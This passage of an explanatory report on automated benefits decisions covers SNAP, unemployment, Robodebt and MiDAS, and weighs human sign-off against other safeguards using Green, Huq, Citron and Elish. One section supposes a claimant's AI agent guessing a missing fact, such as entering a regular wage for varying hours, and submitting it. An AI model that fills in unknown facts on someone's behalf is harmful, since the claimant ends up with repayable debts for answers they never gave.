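No benefits agency appears to let a language-model agent deny or stop a benefit on its own. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools assist staff, and employees also make the decisions in the British test on Universal Credit reviews. Colorado has piloted tools to help its unemployment staff. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information at the start of an unemployment claim, which could prevent some of the gaps that caused the models to fail in Colorado's test.

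The requirement that civil servants decide SNAP eligibility also limits what states can automate. According to Food and Nutrition Service guidance, it applies to any change to a case that may affect someone's eligibility or benefits. Under the agency's 2025 memo, states must also notify it if they substantially increase their reliance on automation for work these employees used to do. Unemployment insurance and Medicaid have their own rules.

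Much simpler software, such as the Texas bot that acts on death records, already comes closer to acting alone. Conventional eligibility systems like the one that failed Marie Noon in Michigan now face a flood of changes required by the 2025 budget law, as Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *'I just wanted to give up'*.

An AI check can also lead to a denial indirectly. For example, a tool might flag a mismatch between a pay slip and the wage on an application, and a caseworker then asks the household to explain. The letter goes to an old address, nobody replies, and the caseworker closes the case. A person made every decision, and the file does lack the requested explanation, but the household might still have its benefit if the tool had not raised a false alarm. To find such cases, an agency would have to trace each flag to its final outcome.

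### Claimants' own use of AI agents

Claimants can use language models too, to find out whether they qualify, complete forms or write appeals. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many do so, or how often they let an agent act for them. Axios reports that some states are introducing AI chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Feng mentions Public Benefits Bench, a benchmark that grades models' advice on SNAP in particular states.

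An agent could be most useful at the steps where eligible people fail to get or keep benefits. It could check an online account every day, notice a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline and remind the claimant to find their pay slips. Many people accused of fraud through MiDAS did not see the questionnaire in time. An agent could also compare a denial letter with the state's rules and draft a hearing request before the deadline for keeping the benefit during an appeal.

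An agent that guesses at a missing fact, as the models did in Colorado's test, could leave the claimant in debt. If it enters a regular weekly wage for someone whose hours vary, the household may receive too much SNAP and have to repay it. The state would deduct more each month if it treated the mistake as intentional, and the claimant would have to explain an answer they may never have read.

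## Arguments for and against requiring human sign-off

Governments widely endorse the idea that a person should have the last word on important automated decisions. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as supporters of this idea. One version gives people a right to contest a decision. Requiring sign-off before a decision takes effect is stricter, because an official must approve every case, including those of claimants who would never have complained.

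The argument for requiring human sign-off has three premises. First, an official who looks at a case can notice something the software missed. Second, the public can hold a named official responsible. Third, an agency that needs an official to sign off on each decision cannot make as many decisions, so a fault in the software harms fewer people before someone finds it.

### What an official can notice

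Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. But an official's chance of finding a mistake depends heavily on the kind of mistake.

| Kind of error | Example | What the official sees | What would correct it |
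|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The software applies an income limit that the law does not contain | A correct calculation | Testing the software against the law |
| Missing fact | The travel records omit a parent's return flight | A file that looks complete | Contact with the claimant, or a second set of records |
| Slip visible in the file | The payslip shows $1,200 and the case record $2,100 | Two figures that disagree | A careful reading |

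Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another cut off food assistance to people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Eligibility workers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the final decisions, yet the state still made hundreds of thousands of mistakes. A worker who checked a cancer patient's income against the system's limit would not have found the error, because the limit itself was wrong.

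Some workers evidently knew the results were wrong, because they entered fictitious data to get around the errors. That could help the claimant they were serving, but the rule stayed in place for everyone else.

A wrong rule can also exclude people before there is a decision to sign off on. In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf, although state law entitled them to apply. There was no other way to apply, so eligibility workers could not work around the missing option.

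Michigan's re-review suggests that human sign-off may catch few errors. Reading the file carefully might have caught only about 5 per cent of the reversed fraud findings that had involved staff, the cases with no overpayment at all. Nearly all the others came from averaged wages or missing information. An office with sound rules but careless data entry would have a very different mix of errors, and sign-off would be more useful there.

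When a record is missing a fact, an agency can make the error visible to the official by providing a second record to compare it with. For example, payroll data can reveal the error when travel records are missing a British parent's return flight.

Staff can notice wrong rules too, though usually by seeing the same odd result many times, as Michigan's employees did before their director switched off the automatic fraud decisions. They then need to report the problem to someone with the power to stop the system, and a duty to sign each case doesn't give them such a person.

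### Who takes the blame

Human sign-off makes an official responsible for each decision, which is supposed to make officials careful and gives claimants someone to question. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. This is an advantage if the official remembers the case or wrote down the reasons. An official who spends a minute on each case approves about 440 a day and will be able to explain little about any of them.

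Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the design of the plant made it hard to control and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks. An official who signs a debt notice after seeing only an averaged income is in a similar position.

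However, blame in the large benefits scandals has mostly gone higher up. The Robodebt inquiry concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and the claimants in *Cahoo* sued managers and contractors. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. The overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, and by then investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Benefit errors also usually emerge slowly, which may explain why the blame has gone higher up.

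Elish's "crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, is therefore more plausible for individual complaints than for national scandals. In the Dutch city that uses Avola, for example, a complaint about a wrong refusal goes to the caseworker who followed the software's advice. Elish also limits her argument to how the public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside.

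Making officials personally responsible for decisions could also lead to more wrongful refusals if they expect blame only for wrongful approvals. An official who approves a fraudulent claim may have to answer for it when the fraud is discovered, while a claimant who is wrongly refused may give up without complaining.

### What a signature does for the agency

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, makes the best-known case against relying on sign-off. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveys 41 policies and cites evidence suggesting that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize faulty tools without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

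Requiring human sign-off can let an agency avoid improving a flawed model. If critics show that a fraud model often flags innocent people, the agency can reply that an official makes every decision, which shifts the debate from the model to the official's diligence. Britain's benefits department came close to this when it called its employees "the ultimate safeguard" in an assessment that had found problems with its model.

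A human decision-maker can also help make a tool acceptable in court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As Huq notes, the court ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor in whether someone could safely stay in the community, so a judge still had to decide. The court let judges keep using the tool even though, according to Stewart, the defendant could not verify his own score.

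In benefits cases, human sign-off seems to help the agency most when the claimant's rights depend on whether the decision was automated. This is a problem in Europe because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Michigan, the *Bauserman* settlement excluded people whose original fraud finding came from an employee, even if the employee had applied the same rules as the computer.

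Human sign-off helps much less when the complaint is about notice, a hearing or the legal basis for a debt. The court in *Goldberg* rejected New York's procedure even though it included approval by three officials, and the judge in *Cahoo* held that claimants could lose property without due process whether or not an employee had handled the case.

Supporters of sign-off can reply that Green's evidence counts against careless review and that agencies could review decisions more carefully. Citron recommends training officials about automation bias and making them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision, and cites studies in which such measures reduced the bias. A warning alone may not be enough, since professionals in the European Commission's experiment who knew that a model might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as they followed a fair one.

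Green accepts some uses of human review. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. He disagrees with supporters of sign-off largely over the burden of proof. Under his proposal, an agency could not assume that its officials will catch mistakes just because it has told them to.

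Officials could still mislead reviewers, as they did when they left income averaging out of the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet. But in a public review, outsiders who knew benefits law might have asked how the department planned to work out fortnightly income from a year's wages.

### Twenty thousand cases a week

At its peak, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. If an agency proposes that many decisions a week, the number of reviewers it needs depends almost entirely on how long each review takes. The figures in the table are for reviewers who spend all of a 37-hour week on reviews and cost $30 an hour.

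| Time per case | Hours needed each week | Full-time reviewers | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 60,000 | about 1,620 | $90 |
| 30 minutes | 10,000 | about 270 | $15 |
| 5 minutes | 1,667 | about 45 | $2.50 |
| 1 minute | 333 | 9 | $0.50 |

Leave, training and telephone calls would raise these numbers. An agency with nine reviewers and one with 270 could both truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

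According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to use generative AI to cut the time needed for an unemployment benefits ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend an outcome. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement.

A referee presumably spends much of the three hours writing, and might safely hand that work to the tool. But five minutes is hardly enough to read the transcript of a long hearing, so the referee would often have to trust the tool's account of it. Investigating referees' disagreements with the tool could expose its faults, but it could also discourage referees from disagreeing, especially if nobody investigates the rulings they accept.

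Reviewers outside public benefits face time pressure too. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Gmail account bans are "on a tight schedule".

The table is also relevant to the claim that sign-off slows mass error. If an agency has 100 reviewers and requires 30 minutes for each case, it can decide 7,400 cases a week. If half of the software's proposals are wrong and ten weeks pass before anyone finds out, 37,000 people receive a wrong decision. At 20,000 cases a week, the number would be 100,000, so the slower pace protects 63,000 people even if the reviewers never catch a mistake.

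If the agency sets no minimum review time, it can have the same 100 people review all 20,000 cases at about 11 minutes each. Officials then sign every decision without slowing the process.

The main obstacle to human sign-off in Robodebt was probably that proper checks would have removed many of the debts, which would have reduced the government's expected savings. Wages would have reduced them less. If 270 reviewers had been paid A$100,000 each a year, they would have cost A$27 million, or about 8 per cent of the A$340 million a year that the government expected to save from the wider budget package.

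Huq accepts that human involvement acts as friction on state power, but argues that its value depends on what the state is doing. It protects people when it delays 20,000 debt notices, but leaves them without money for food when it delays 20,000 first payments.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision:

- humans might be more accurate
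- people might need a human to hear their side and their reasons
- the state might owe people a reasoned, individual decision
- automation might have bad effects on society as a whole

He finds that none of them justifies such a right. On accuracy, he cites a study in which machine forecasts could have halved repeat offending among released domestic-violence defendants, from 20 to 10 per cent. He also notes that in 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to give up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose which pipes to check, and found far fewer defective ones.

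Langford (2020) also argues that critics of automation should weigh machine failures against human ones. This seems fair, since Michigan withdrew many fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Huq thinks a good system might spare claimants some of the stigma of asking an official for help.

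His argument against sign-off is weaker for benefits than it first seems. One of his objections is that individuals would invoke a right to human review too erratically for it to be a reliable check on the system, whereas sign-off before action applies to everyone automatically. He also wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. There is more evidence now, and it mostly weakens the case for sign-off.

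Huq considers machines good at predictions when there is enough past data, but unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. A fraud finding concerns what a claimant did and intended, so it is not a prediction.

Huq shows why this matters with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now, and a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were another colour, the friend would no longer believe it was blue, but the owner would still bet that it was.

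Two claimants with the same recorded characteristics get the same risk score, even if only one of them lied. The score may be a good reason to open their files, but it cannot show which of them committed fraud. Huq accepts that this difference matters for blame and deterrence, but he doesn't think it supports a general right to a human decision.

### One correction for every case

Software has the advantage that an agency only has to correct it once. If 270 reviewers have all misunderstood a rule, the agency has to retrain each of them, and some may forget the correction.

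Citron uses this point to criticise the *Mathews* test, under which courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefits. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find the fault that ended one child's Medicaid. That seems absurdly expensive for a single hearing, but if the same fault affects 5,000 other people, the fee comes to about $10 per person. Citron argues that courts should count those people when deciding whether to allow the expert's evidence.

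Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that an agency can often reuse one evaluation of an AI system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. Stewart adds that an algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases, which leaves patterns that outsiders can test. Such patterns are much harder to find in the decisions of hundreds of tired officials.

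This argument is strong when the rules are wrong but much weaker when facts are missing, because the detail that would prevent harm to one claimant doesn't help decide the next claim. It also assumes that the agency is willing to make the correction. Australia's department obeyed each tribunal decision against income averaging but did not correct the system for everyone else. Colorado's programmers left incorrect rules in place for long periods even under pressure to fix them.

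Correcting the software usually affects only later decisions, so someone still has to find the people it has already harmed. A bad update also spreads as fast as a good one. Caputo would therefore require an agency to give notice and explain the expected effects whenever an update significantly changes the outcomes, the reasoning or the groups affected.

### The alternatives compared

Agencies can combine sign-off with other safeguards or replace it with them. They catch different errors, and the delay falls on different people.

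| Safeguard | Error it deals with best | Who bears the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action sign-off | Slips visible in the file | Applicants, or the agency if it keeps paying existing claimants | Reviewers may lack time or trust the software too much |
| Machines may approve but not reject | None by itself; it sends every refusal to a person | Applicants whom the machine does not approve | Wrong approvals can become debts |
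| Contact before action | Missing facts | The agency, if payments continue | Letters may not arrive |
| No collection until the appeal ends | Any error that the claimant can prove | The agency | Some valid debts become impossible to collect |
| Limits on volume | None; fewer people suffer from each error | Whoever is waiting for a decision | Valid cases wait as well |
| Independent sampling of outcomes | Wrong rules and repeated slips | Nobody | It comes too late for people already harmed |
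| Agency liability | Errors that claimants can prove in court | Claimants, who wait for compensation | Most people never sue |

Letting machines approve claims but not reject them is attractive because officials can then spend their time on cases where a mistake would take something away from a claimant. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) adopts this rule for humanitarian aid, where the software "may not reject anyone on its own" and only builds a queue for human review. Nobody has yet trained the system on real data. But when there is too little money for everyone, it can run out before some people's turn, which in effect rejects them without a formal refusal.

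Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households by their mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29 per cent. It missed 53 per cent of the people it was meant to help, while the geographic methods available to the government would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. A ban on automatic rejections would not have helped the households that the programme ranked too low.

Automatic approval can also harm the people it is supposed to favour. If software approves the wrong amount and a SNAP household receives $100 a month too much for a year, the household has to repay $1,200. The rule would protect claimants better if the agency wrote off its own mistakes, but the public would then pay for those mistakes.

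Contacting claimants before acting is the only safeguard in the table that reliably brings in a missing fact before they lose money. The message has to reach them, unlike the questionnaires that many people in Michigan never saw. An agency could require staff to telephone or try a second address before acting on a claimant's failure to respond. Each additional attempt takes staff time and may mean another payment to someone who is no longer eligible.

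Pausing collection protects people who appeal, whatever kind of error the agency made. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against debts of $2,000 each, and 300 of them owe nothing. Collecting at once would take $600,000 from those 300. If the agency waits and 10 per cent of the $1.4 million in valid debts becomes uncollectable, it loses $140,000.

The balance changes if the agency's findings are more reliable. If only 50 of the 1,000 debts are wrong, the pause protects people from $100,000 in wrongful collection but costs the agency $190,000. The argument against a pause should therefore be weakest for an agency that accuses people carelessly.

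Organised fraud is the best argument for acting faster. The gang that used false addresses in the Netherlands would have gained from a month's notice and a long appeal. When agencies have specific evidence of a false identity, they could freeze payments at once and offer a hearing within days. This exception would need tight limits, since the Dutch authorities also stopped payments to innocent parents because a childcare provider was suspected of fraud.

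An agency can limit the number of automated decisions without knowing what is wrong with the software. It could send 500 notices, wait for the replies and appeals, and expand only if few notices turn out to be mistaken. The agency would then take longer to pursue valid debts, and some of the money would be gone by the time it asked. For new applications, a limit on decisions creates a queue, which is a poor way to protect someone who has no income.

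Independently re-examining a random sample of decisions takes far less staff time than reviewing every case. Thoroughly re-examining 400 decisions at three hours each would take about 32 people one week, whereas 30-minute reviews of all 20,000 cases would take 270 people every week. If 20 per cent of the sample were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 16 and 24 per cent. The staff would have to speak to claimants as well as read files, or they would miss the same facts as the original reviewers. They would also have to check whether the rules comply with the law.

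Human sign-off only works if agencies keep people who know how to decide a case without the software. *The Automated Administrative State* argues that agencies give up the expertise that justifies their authority when they automate, and that they should adopt only tools that strengthen that expertise.

Caputo wants auditors to check the reviewers too, by looking for approvals too fast to involve any reading and for officials who never override the system. He also wants courts to presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency has met defined audit standards. That would encourage agencies to test their systems, but an audit certificate could then give them the kind of protection that Green criticises signatures for providing. Caputo would let claimants challenge specific flaws using a published file on how the agency built, tested and monitored the system, though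 few people who have just lost their benefits could do this without help.

Liability gives an agency a financial reason to prevent all these errors only if enough people claim compensation. Suppose an agency collects $1,000 from each wrongful debt and must pay $5,000 to anyone who sues successfully. If 6 per cent do, roughly the share of accused people who joined the *Bauserman* settlement, the agency pays an average of $300 per debt and keeps $700. It would stop profiting only if at least 20 per cent sued successfully.

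Claimants may also need evidence about the system to win. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms, in benefits and other fields. Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to such evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't show that access causes people to win. Citron would require systems to record the facts and rules behind every decision, which would at least give claimants something to examine.
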